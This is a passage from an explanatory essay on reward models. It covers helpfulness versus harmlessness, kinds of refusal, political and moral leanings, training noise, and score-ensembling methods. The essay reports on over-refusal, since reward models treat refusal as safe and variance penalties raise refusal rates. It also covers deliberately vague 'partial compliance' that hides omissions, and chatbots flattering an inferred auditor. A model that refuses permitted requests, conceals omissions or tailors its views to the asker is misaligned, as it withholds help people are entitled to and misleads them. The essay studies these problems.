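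A second experiment gives better evidence of a conflict. The neurons important for helpfulness and those important for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with about 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. Removing the shared neurons from models trained on both goals lowered accuracy on safety tasks by 10 percentage points, while removing the neurons specific to either goal lowered it by about 1 point or less. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-goal models into the models trained on both. On safety tasks, activations from the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model tended to change accuracy in opposite directions, an effect that did not appear with randomly chosen neurons and was almost absent on helpfulness tasks.

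The largest of these models has only 1.7 billion parameters, and larger reward models might distinguish the two goals better. But the training data is still widely used. The researchers count more than 500 public reward models trained on it, some of which may also have learned to treat a refusal as the safe choice.

### One request, five answers

So far the tests have mostly involved a choice between refusing and complying, with one answer marked as correct. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied requests for which the right answer depends on why someone is asking. They also used five kinds of answer. Applied to the earlier question about household chemicals, these would be roughly as follows:

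- A direct refusal declines without any explanation.
- An explained refusal declines and mentions the danger of toxic gas.
- A redirection declines but offers something related, such as general advice on storing cleaning products.
- Partial compliance talks about the topic in general terms, perhaps about ventilation and reading labels, without naming the chemicals or admitting that it has left anything out.
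- Full compliance names the chemicals and explains the reaction.

The researchers wrote 45 neutral-sounding queries with the help of GPT-4o and gave each a benign and a malicious motive. One query asks for classic jokes. In the benign version the user is collecting them for a light-hearted book, and in the malicious version the user wants to turn them into something offensive. Six people checked the motives, and the researchers kept a query only if at least five agreed with the intended labels. The researchers also took 440 queries from an existing dataset, CASE-Bench, that look harmful but can become harmless in context.

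Five reward models then scored all five kinds of answer to requests that gave no motive, a benign motive or a malicious one. GPT-4o also scored the answers, on a scale from −3 to 3.

Adding a motive made a large difference. For the neutral-sounding queries, most reward models favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct or explained refusals when it was malicious. This shows that they at least use context when it is provided.

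The reward models' rankings differed much more on the harmful-looking queries. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a reward model from the Tulu series ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the other models ranked it lower. Ranking full compliance first is sensible when the user has an innocent reason, but looks like an error when the user has announced a malicious purpose. Queries without a stated motive often have no agreed label, and the rankings there differ over requests that really are borderline.

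QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 share a base model and scored 95.8% and 96.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, so their choices can differ on at most 7.3% of its prompts. Yet they rank full compliance differently on the harmful-looking queries. Two reward models can evidently agree on nearly all the clear refusals and still score responses to ambiguous requests differently.

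The ambiguity of the requests may not be the whole explanation, because the answers also differ. The compliant answers in RewardBench 2 include some from models with weak safety training and some the researchers got by bypassing a model's safeguards. Zheng and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4o, and they define full compliance as a complete, specific answer that still maintains ethical standards. A cautious but complete answer to an alarming question could deserve first place even under a fairly strict view of harm. The published rankings don't show how often two reward models disagree about individual queries, and there is no matched set of ordinary queries for comparison.

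Reward models often scored partial compliance lowest of the four kinds of refusal, and several scored direct refusals highest when the motive was malicious. People preferred almost the opposite. Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and had each act out eight requests, half with a benign motive and half with a malicious one. Participants rated every answer on several seven-point scales, including how helpful, frustrating and ethically appropriate it was.

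Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with bad intentions. Every form of refusal worsened the ratings, but partial compliance hurt ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell between the two. Ratings depended most on how well the answer matched what the participant expected, and motive alone made very little difference.

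Zheng and colleagues seem too quick to treat the gap between these ratings and the reward scores as a failure of the reward models. The participants rated the answers from the asker's point of view, and someone pretending to have a malicious purpose has no reason to value a refusal. A reward model has to account for other people who might be harmed. The researchers also couldn't check how consistently the participants played their roles.

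Partial compliance means giving an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague", and people may like it partly because they don't notice that it is a refusal. A rater who cares about honesty could reasonably prefer an open refusal, and a rater who cares about completeness would also mark the vague answer down. A low score for partial compliance might therefore reflect a real preference in the training labels. It might also reflect a lack of examples, since the nine chatbots Zheng and colleagues tested seldom answered this way and preference datasets consist largely of chatbot answers.

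## How reward models score political and moral questions

Contested political questions have no official right answer to test reward models against, so researchers have studied the models' preferences by having them score survey options, partisan statements and even single words. Each method detects some kinds of disagreement and misses others.

### One policy question and three answers

Suppose a user asks whether the country should introduce compulsory national service for 18-year-olds, an idea with supporters and opponents on both the left and the right. One answer argues for it, because a year of service teaches practical skills and mixes people who would otherwise never meet. Another argues against it, because the state would be taking a year from young people without their consent and delaying their work and study. The third gives both arguments and explains which facts and values the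 choice depends on. Here are invented scores from three reward models:

| Reward model | Answer for | Answer against | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Reward models D and E favour different sides on national service, but both score the balanced answer highest. Training a chatbot against either one would push it toward balance, provided it writes balanced answers often enough for training to reinforce them. D and F favour the same side, but F scores an answer that takes that side above the balanced one, so training against F would produce a chatbot that argues for national service.

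The three answers form three pairs. D and E rank one pair in opposite order, and D and F rank two that way. In a test that compared only one-sided answers, D would agree completely with F and disagree with E. The results would be reversed if every comparison were between a balanced answer and a one-sided one.

Two margins measure these differences separately. The first is the score of the answer in favor minus the score of the answer against, which is 2 for D, −2 for E and 2 for F. The second is the score of the balanced answer minus the average score of the other two, which is 2 for D, 2 for E and −2 for F. Only the signs of these margins are safe to compare across reward models.

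Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to stay out of such disputes by default, so of the three, only F conflicts with their published rules. Some raters might still prefer F, since people can approve less of a balanced answer than of one that takes their side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measured this drop in approval on 20 issues.

A balanced answer can also get a low score for being empty. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two common types of empty answer. One is a short, encyclopedia-style reply with almost no substance, and the other is a long list of facts about both sides that ends by noting that the matter is still debated. A reward model that gives these answers low scores may be penalizing their emptiness rather than their balance.

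In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) score the argument for each side separately, which distinguishes an answer that develops both positions from one that develops neither. They generated nine answers to each of 200 political questions, varying how strongly the answers argued for each side, and had five standard reward models score all 1,800. This experiment is close to ideal, but the published results for those five models are correlations between overall rankings, which don't separate the effects of the two sides' arguments.

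### Whose opinions score highest

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with opinion surveys. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle gave seven open reward models each question with each option as the answer, and converted the scores into shares:

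share of an option = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the options)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Elle then compared the shares with the proportion of respondents who chose each option. Alignment is 1 minus a fraction, which is the distance between the two sets of shares divided by the largest possible distance. For options with a natural order, the distance depends on how far along the scale the shares would have to move.

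The reward models differed a great deal. The second dataset, PRISM, was built from people's conversations with language models. On it, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for a model based on Pythia, a family of open language models. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

The formula is sensitive to the units of the scores, so Beaver's result does not necessarily mean that it scores less popular opinions higher. Suppose respondents split 45%, 30% and 25% over three ordered options, and two reward models rank those options identically. The first gives them 1, 0.5 and 0 points, which become shares of about 51%, 31% and 19%. The second gives them 10, 5 and 0 points, so the first option gets more than 99%. Their alignments are 0.94 and 0.60, although both models rank every pair of options the same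 way. Some of the spread that Elle found may therefore come from how widely each model's scores are spaced.

Elle puts more weight on the finding that the seven reward models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups. Agreement was very high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), lower for education (0.42), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched respondents were people from the American South with less formal education. People with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matched.

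The reward models are consistently closest to the same groups, but they can still prefer opposite options on many questions, because alignment is an average over hundreds of them. The consistency may also come from reward models giving all the options nearly equal shares. A model that does this will best match whichever groups are most divided among themselves, and people with strong ideologies probably answer more uniformly than most.

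Surveys are tied to real public opinion, but partisan statements test stance more directly. The best-known example is now mostly of historical interest. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

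Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones, hoping to remove subjectivity. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. Style seemed to explain the lean for only one of the datasets, and the researchers leave the cause open. Partisan statements on either side often combine a factual claim with a value judgement, so the models may partly have been scoring the factual claims, correctly or not.

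The lean also varied by topic. For the three open reward models, adding the overall lean to each topic's adjustment gives a gap of about 1.37 points in favour of the left-leaning statement on climate change and about 0.13 in favour of the right-leaning one on taxation. For the truthfulness-trained models, the largest gap toward the right is on the death penalty, at about 0.15. These numbers pool raw scores from models that score in different units, so the directions are more informative than the sizes.

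Two reward models can have the same average lean and still disagree on many particular questions. If each preferred the left-leaning statement in 60% of pairs, they could still make opposite choices in up to 80% of pairs. Because every statement takes a side, the test could detect the difference between D and E but not the difference between D and F.

Chatbots still lean left, at least by default. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found this lean in six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their answers moved well to the right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. Elle tried something similar on reward models by adding to the prompt either a description of a demographic group or an instruction to answer as a member of it. This had little effect, and more often than not it made the match with the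 group worse. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may respond more.

### What one-word answers show

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* scores every possible one-token answer to a question, so it can find preferences that the builders of a test with prepared answers might not think to include. A token is the unit of text a language model works with, usually a word or part of a word. Ten reward models scored their entire vocabularies as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Google's Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Nine of the ten models were among the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

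Every pair of reward models had positively correlated rankings, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. Even two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to quite different words. The one based on Gemma ranked versions of "love" at the top, along with "felicity", "wonder" and the obscure coinage "sonder". The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models had the same preference data and traces the contrast to their base models.

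The 2025 study used regression to test four possible predictors of how closely reward models resemble each other: a shared base model, a shared developer, similar size and similar rank on RewardBench. Each was significant alone, but when they were combined, the other three added little to rank similarity. The best regression had a coefficient of 0.69 for rank similarity and 0.05 for base model, and explained 80% of the variation. The study suggests that a high rank reflects alignment with the same external standard, so models of similar rank come to resemble each other.

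That reading needs some caution because rank was correlated with the other predictors. Models close in rank often had the same base model and size. Those ranked 2, 3 and 5 were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and those ranked 10, 11 and 12 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The measure of rank similarity, 1/(1 + difference in rank), also falls fast, from 0.5 for neighbours to 0.09 for models ten places apart. A full table of correlations also includes each model's perfect correlation with itself, where rank similarity is 1. If the regression included those ten entries, they would have raised both the coefficient and the R².

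Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well for both "best" and "worst", so the two rankings weren't simple opposites.

Longer answers showed a similar pattern. The researchers used an automated search to find replies that the small Gemma-based reward model scored highly, and replies that stressed the subjectivity of the question did well. This is the study's closest evidence on the difference between D and F, because it concerns a preference for not giving a verdict. But it comes from a single model, and many of the replies were ungrammatical.

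With one-word answers, researchers don't have to choose which candidates to score, and length can't distort the comparison. A difference as plain as "love" against "freedom" is also hard to dismiss as a quirk of wording. These answers show that reward models with similar benchmark scores can have different general leanings.

Scores for single words can't show a position on policy. A supporter of national service might appeal to the freedom of a well-defended country, and an opponent to the freedom of the 18-year-olds who would have to serve. A single word has no room for reasons, qualifications or the other side's case, so it can't be balanced the way a full answer can. Reward models also learn from full replies, and a single token is very different from anything in their training data. Nobody has shown that a reward model's preference for "freedom" predicts which argument about conscription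 it would prefer.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of a Washington Post test that limited chatbots to 30 words on hot-button issues.

### Moral judgements and the wording of the prompt

Moral questions often have agreed answers, and reward models mostly agree on those questions. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models and the rest chat models trained with DPO, and studied five of the reward models closely. Each item in one dataset describes a situation and two actions, only one of which follows a social norm. When the norm was not stated, the five models preferred the norm-following action in 88.0% to 95.1% of cases. Given those accuracies, any two of the five can disagree on at most 22.2% of cases.

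Reward models disagreed much more on another dataset, ETHICS, but most of this disagreement disappeared when the prompt gave an explicit instruction. One part of ETHICS pairs short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. When the models scored these descriptions as answers to the same generic question, accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 89.3%, so the best and worst models must have made opposite choices on at least 49.9% of the pairs. With the explicit instruction, accuracy rose to between 95.9% and 99.6%, so any two of the models could disagree on at most 8.2%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the worst model on the generic question, went from 39.4% to 99.6%.

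A reward model can appear to have unusual moral values because it misinterpreted the task. When two reward models disagree on a political question, rewording the prompt is a useful check before drawing conclusions about their values, particularly if the answers are bare survey options, as in Elle's study.

Reward models can also strongly favor one of two sentences when neither is better. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored 240 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was female or male. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 chose the female version about 27% of the time and Eurus-RM-7B about 65%, so they made opposite choices on at least 38% of the pairs. An explicit instruction raised the Skywork model's figure to about 39%.

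Ghazaryan and Dönmez take the lack of a common direction as a sign that gender preferences are largely specific to individual training runs. The comparison can't establish this, because the five reward models also differ in their base models, training data and size. The pairs do show that reward models can frequently disagree in sign even when no moral question is involved.

### When reward models agree on a divisive question

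Agreement among reward models is just as easy to misread. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the answer for national service and 45% prefer the answer against. The best margin between the two scores is then about 0.2. Ten reward models that learned this split perfectly would all score the answer for national service higher, so their rate of sign disagreement would be zero even though the raters are almost evenly divided.

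A small margin between two answers' reward scores should in principle show that people are split over them, but it may be unreliable in those cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models match human ratings less well on answers that annotators disagree about.

The 55% are also a majority of the raters, who may not resemble the public. When many reward models learn from one dataset, as hundreds have from Anthropic's, they all learn the majority view of the same group of raters. Reward models can also share a base model or have related training data, which is less obvious. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, three have Llama 3 or 3.1 base models, and INF-ORM's developers trained it on a dataset derived from Skywork's. The models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness all started from Pythia, so 11 results out of 12 are weaker evidence than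 11 independent results would be.

Separate datasets can lean the same way politically. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three model families with no overlap in their training text. In every training dataset it studied, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. Reward models built on such base models could share a lean without sharing any documents or raters. The imbalance doesn't prove that this happened, but it makes agreement between the reward models much weaker evidence about the question itself.

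Reward models can agree on a stereotype, so their agreement doesn't show that a preference is correct. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of a text. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the reverse. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the reverse. Across the wider group of models, the base-model family was a better predictor of whether a model avoided racial and religious stereotypes than benchmark rank was.

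Agreement would mean more if the reward models had different base models and learned from people who disagree. Researchers could train one reward model on labels from supporters of national service and another on labels from opponents. The models would presumably score the one-sided answers differently. If both still scored the balanced answer highest, shared political sympathies among the raters could not explain the agreement.

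## Training noise and differences inherited from base models

Two reward models trained on labels from raters with opposing views would probably disagree about national service. Two models trained on the same labels might sometimes disagree too, because training involves chance. Before attributing a disagreement to the raters or to the meaning of "harmless", researchers need to know how much disagreement chance alone would produce.

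### The layers of variation

Strictly defined, training noise is the variation that remains between reward models trained with the same preference data, base model and labelling instructions. Most of it occurs because the part of the model that outputs the score starts from random numbers and the training program shuffles the preference pairs. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, controls both.

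People often use "noise" for other differences too, but those have their own causes:

| Layer | What differs between the reward models |
|---|---|
| Training noise | The starting numbers of the scoring part and the order of the pairs |
| Pretraining seed | The starting numbers of the base model and the sample of text it learned from |
| Base model | The whole model family, such as Llama or Gemma, with its own text, design and size |
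| Preference data | The pairs, and the people or AI systems that labelled them |
| Labelling instructions | The guidance those people or systems had |

Take one preference pair and let V be the variance of its margin across a large population of reward models. If the layers act independently, their variances add up:

V(total) = V(noise) + V(pretraining seed) + V(base model) + V(preference data) + V(instructions)

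If the layers interact, the sum needs extra terms. For example, a base model with a strong lean might change less when trained on a given dataset. Rates of sign disagreement don't add this way. For example, if noise alone makes two randomly chosen reward models disagree half the time on a perfectly tied pair, adding a second random layer leaves the rate at half.

To measure how much each layer contributes, researchers have to vary it separately from the others. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) does this for AI agents, combining three independent draws of training data with eight seeds on each of three tasks. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, while the data draw explained roughly 16–22% on two tasks and 48% on the hardest. Much of the remainder was variation between runs that neither factor explained. Telling apart two conditions with highly variable results would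 have taken about 46 seeds. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for reward models on refusals.

### Ten scoring layers on one frozen base

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble of ten scoring layers on a single reward model. They first trained one complete reward model from Gemma 2B on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they attached nine more scoring layers, froze the roughly two billion weights underneath, and trained all ten layers on the same data for another half pass. Each scoring layer has 2,048 weights, so training could adjust only 20,480 weights at this stage.

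The median variance of the scores is at least 3.81 in every RewardBench category, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Banerjee and colleagues also report the mean variance of the margins, which was 2.37 on Chat, 1.56 on Safety, 0.80 on Chat Hard and 0.09 on Reasoning. Safety has the second-highest mean after Chat, the same position it has in the medians.

The ten layers in the 2025 paper had the same base, data and labels, so only chance can explain the variance. All of it is therefore training noise in the strict sense, even where it changes which answer scores higher. The paper instead concludes that the variance reflects real differences in learned preferences "rather than superficial noise".

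Because the base model is frozen, the experiment may underestimate training noise. All ten layers receive the same 2,048 numbers describing each answer and can differ only in how they weight them. Ten full training runs could also differ in how they represent a refusal, which would add variance that this experiment does not measure.

The test might also exaggerate the noise. Nine of the ten layers started from random weights and had only about 2,000 updates. At the test's learning rate, a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total, comparable to common starting values, so some of the spread may be left over from the random start.

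### Why noise gathers on close pairs

Suppose that a preference pair has a true margin m, the average that reward models would give it over many training runs. Each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. A reward model then prefers answer 1 with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Two reward models disagree when one prefers answer 1 and the other prefers answer 2, which can happen in two ways:

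P(sign disagreement) = 2Φ(m/s)Φ(−m/s)

| True margin | Chance that two reward models disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5s | 43% |
| s | 27% |
| 2s | 4% |
| 3s | 0.3% |

The formula doesn't include the topic of the prompt or the clarity of any concept. For example, two equally well-written refusals of a request for a bomb recipe have a true margin close to 0, so two reward models will disagree about which is better nearly half the time, even though everyone agrees that refusing is harmless and complying isn't.

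Noise of the same size on every pair can cause more disagreement on borderline pairs if more of them have small true margins. In a hypothetical example, 60% of borderline pairs have a true margin of 0.5s and the rest have 2s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each model's margin. Only 10% of ordinary pairs have a margin of 0.5s, and the rest have 2s. Two reward models would then disagree on about 27% of the borderline pairs and 8% of the ordinary ones. Matched controls are meant to remove this effect.

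Contested questions should have small margins, since the best margin shrinks as raters approach an even split. If s is 0.5 and raters split 55 to 45, the true margin is 0.2 and two reward models disagree about 45% of the time. If raters split 95 to 5, the models almost never disagree. A little noise is therefore enough to make reward models disagree on contested questions where perfectly trained ones would all agree.

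*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) provides measurements for the formula. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for each pair. Here a positive margin means the model scored the answer the raters chose higher than the other one.

| Mean margin | Standard deviation | Mean divided by standard deviation | Chance of disagreement from the formula |
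|---|---|---|---|
| 9.16 | 0.99 | 9.3 | Practically 0 |
| 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 50% |
| −5.86 | 0.75 | −7.8 | Practically 0 |

The noise was larger for pairs with large margins in either direction, and the near-tie had the smallest standard deviation of the three. Reward models would still split on the near-tie because its margin is even smaller than its standard deviation. On the last pair, the ten models reliably prefer the answer that the raters rejected. The researchers suspect that such labels are wrong, though a rater with unusual views would produce the same pattern.

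The rate of disagreement depends only on the ratio of m to s, so a pair with a margin of 1 and noise of 1 gives the same 27% as a pair with a margin of 3 and noise of 3. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) identifies a similar problem in preference labels, where different combinations of average reward and variance imply the same preference probabilities. If two reward models often disagree about refusals, the answers may be close in quality, or the training data may contain few similar requests, which gives chance more influence on the scores. Repeated training runs can distinguish these cases because they show the size of the margins as well as their signs.

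### Changing the base model's random seed

Reward models can also differ because of the pretraining seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues designed their 2023 experiment to separate this effect from training noise. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

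The table shows how often two of these reward models picked different answers on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

| Size of base model | Best of 2, same pretraining seed | Best of 2, different pretraining seeds | Best of 16, same pretraining seed | Best of 16, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 11.5% | 19.5% | 38.0% | 59.4% |
| 770 million | 12.6% | 19.0% | 42.1% | 58.7% |
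| 3 billion | 14.0% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 56.4% |

When reward models choose between two answers, sign disagreement means that they pick different ones. Training noise alone made them disagree 11.5% to 14.0% of the time, and changing the pretraining seed raised the rate to about 19%. The better-known finding that reward models picked different answers more than half the time comes from choosing among 16 answers. Several of the best answers are likely to have close scores, so a small scoring difference can change which one ranks first.

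These rates allow a rough estimate of the first two terms in the sum. If margins across pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, two reward models whose margins have correlation ρ disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of them. For the middle size, the formula gives a correlation of 0.92 with the same pretraining seed and 0.83 with different ones. Training noise then accounts for about 8% of the variance in margins and the pretraining seed for about another 10%, while all 25 reward models share the rest. Fairly small amounts of variance can therefore produce a noticeable rate of disagreement.

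Disagreement also grew when the answers became less like the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to write summaries that a reward model would score highly, then compared how other reward models ranked the summaries. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Borderline requests might also increase disagreement if the preference data contains few of them, but the experiment didn't compare refusals with other kinds of answer.

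These models are small and old by current standards, so the rates for newer reward models could be quite different. However, larger T5 models that shared a pretraining seed agreed with each other no more than smaller ones did.

### Llama, Gemma and the values they pass on

A different model family is a much larger change than a different seed. Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in pretraining text, vocabulary and design. Christian and colleagues followed up the contrast between "freedom" and "love" in one-word answers by having ten leading reward models score lists of words that psychologists had sorted by value. They used 54 prompts, half about things like the greatest thing ever and half about things like the worst.

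One list contained agency words, about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and the other contained communion words, about relationships, such as "love" and "family". On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as we would expect if the rankings reflect values.

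The difference is a matter of degree, since an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations leaves a lot of overlap. On average, both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Results for another set of moral word lists were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did on both positive and negative prompts. A reward model that ranks "loyalty" higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing may score the word higher whatever the prompt.

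Christian and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the base model explains about 27% of the variance in how much two reward models' rankings differ. That estimate leaves out similarity in benchmark rank, so the controlled training runs are better evidence.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the 77,000-pair runs, the researchers checked the word rankings every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

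More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to remove most of it. That wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, which kept an even stronger preference for communion words than Gemma's. Two public reward models, one from each of the original families, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

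The same contrast existed before any preference training. In both the base and chat versions, Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. The researchers also compared Llama and Gemma chat models in 21 combinations of sizes. In all 21, "freedom" was more typical of Llama than "love" was, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The training runs used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the gap would change from one run to the next. But chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because its direction was the same in several datasets and in models from other developers. Training with several seeds would still be a useful check. In an experiment on political agreement in language models, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran all its training with three seeds, and each time the models amplified the imbalance in their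 training data.

Nobody has shown that a lean toward agency changes how a reward model scores refusals, and the word lists can't test this. It might, since a model that favors individual choice could give higher scores to answers that let adults take their own risks.

If inherited differences affect refusals, the disagreements they cause should also be concentrated on close pairs. Suppose a pair has an average margin of 0, but the true margin is s for Llama-based reward models and −s for Gemma-based ones, where s is the standard deviation of normally distributed training noise. Two models from the same family disagree 27% of the time, and two from different families disagree 73% of the time. If both margins rise by 4s, to 5s and 3s, disagreement between families falls to about 0.1%, although the inherited difference is unchanged.

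This example also suggests how to tell the two explanations apart. If all the reward models share one true margin, independent noise can make them disagree at most 50% of the time. A rate above 50% across many training runs, or a clearly higher rate between families than within them, is evidence of a systematic difference. Researchers could train reward models on one dataset, using several seeds for each of several base models, then count disagreements on borderline pairs and matched ordinary ones.

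### Methods that treat disagreement as error

Developers rarely need to know why reward models disagree, because they usually want one score to train against. The common methods for combining scores all assume that one correct score exists. Banerjee and colleagues make this assumption explicit by modelling each reward model's score as the true reward plus a normally distributed error. If the errors are independent, averaging ten reward models reduces the typical error by a factor of about 3.

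Disagreement predicts error to some extent. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models with different seeds on separate portions of a dataset, so both training noise and the preference data varied. They then compared the average of the five with a language model whose answers they treated as correct. The two agreed on 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% in the tenth with the highest.

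Many of those high-variance pairs could be near-ties, where being wrong hardly matters. Formenti and colleagues set near-ties aside as possible noise when they looked for serious errors. They trained language models to produce pairs of answers that the five preference models would disagree about, and asked the judge about each of 1,600 pairs up to 11 times. In 9.6% of the pairs, the preference models disagreed strongly and their average preference was the opposite of the judge's. In 7.0%, the judge had also picked the same answer more than 80% of the time, so about three quarters of these errors were not close calls for the judge. But a language model may well repeat itself when asked the same question up to 11 times, so the judge's consistency is weak evidence that people would find the answer clear.

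Suppose a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and five reward models with comparable scales score the guide and a refusal. The scores are invented to show how the methods affect a disputed refusal.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 4 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Three models prefer the guide and two prefer the refusal. The result depends on how the developer combines them:

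| Method | Guide | Refusal | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | Guide |
| Median | 3 | 1 | Guide |
| Lowest score | −3 | 0.5 | Refusal |
| Average minus the standard deviation | −2.2 | 0.6 | Refusal |
| Average minus 0.1 times the variance | 0.03 | 0.99 | Refusal |

Taking the lowest score means that the most negative reward model determines each answer's score. The two penalties lower the score of any answer that reward models score very differently. All three methods favour the refusal here because the reward models give it similar scores but give the guide very different ones. If the pattern were reversed, the methods would favour the guide. A developer who adds a variance penalty as a general precaution may therefore make a chatbot refuse more often without deciding that it should.

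Banerjee and colleagues propose a gentler method that divides by the variance. With two answers, it still favors the one with the higher average score, but less strongly when either variance is large. The guide would still win, but its advantage would be nearly 50 times smaller than if the reward models agreed about it as closely as they do about the refusal. In one set of tests with a 7-billion-parameter language model, dividing by the variance reduced the chance that training made the model worse from 47.2% to 5.8%, while subtracting a tenth of the variance only reduced it to 46.2%. Banerjee and colleagues used a separate reward model, trained on human labels, to judge whether the language model had become worse, so their test also assumes a single correct score.

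Averaging reward models' scores worked well in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. In the helpfulness task, one of the largest reward models picked the best of 32 answers, and its picks beat the starting model's answers in 77.9% of comparisons, as judged by an even larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five such models with different pretraining seeds raised this to 81.6%, while using the lowest of their scores gave 79.2%. Averaging five that shared a pretraining seed gave 80.5%, probably because more of their errors were the same.

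Combining scores from several reward models can't remove errors the models share, such as overvaluing lists, which don't show up as variance between their scores. In the same study, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists after reinforcement learning against an averaged ensemble, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.

Averaging the tattoo guide's scores makes sense if models 4 and 5 scored it low by chance, since new seeds would probably bring their scores closer to the others. If they scored it low because they share a base model, new seeds won't close the gap, and the average depends on how many models from each family the developer happened to include. Adding a sixth model with the same scores as model 5 would lower the guide's average to 0.5, below the refusal's.

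## What it would mean for "harmless" and "helpful" to have no settled answer

Averaging the five scores for the tattoo guide brings us closer to the correct score only if there is one. There may be none if "harmless" is an underdetermined concept, one whose meaning, together with all the relevant facts, does not settle whether it applies to a case. Those facts include ones that nobody has discovered, so a rater's uncertainty isn't enough to make a concept underdetermined. "Harmless" can also be underdetermined for the tattoo guide even though it clearly applies to a pancake recipe and clearly doesn't apply to a plan for robbing a bank.

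### Four ways a concept can leave a case open

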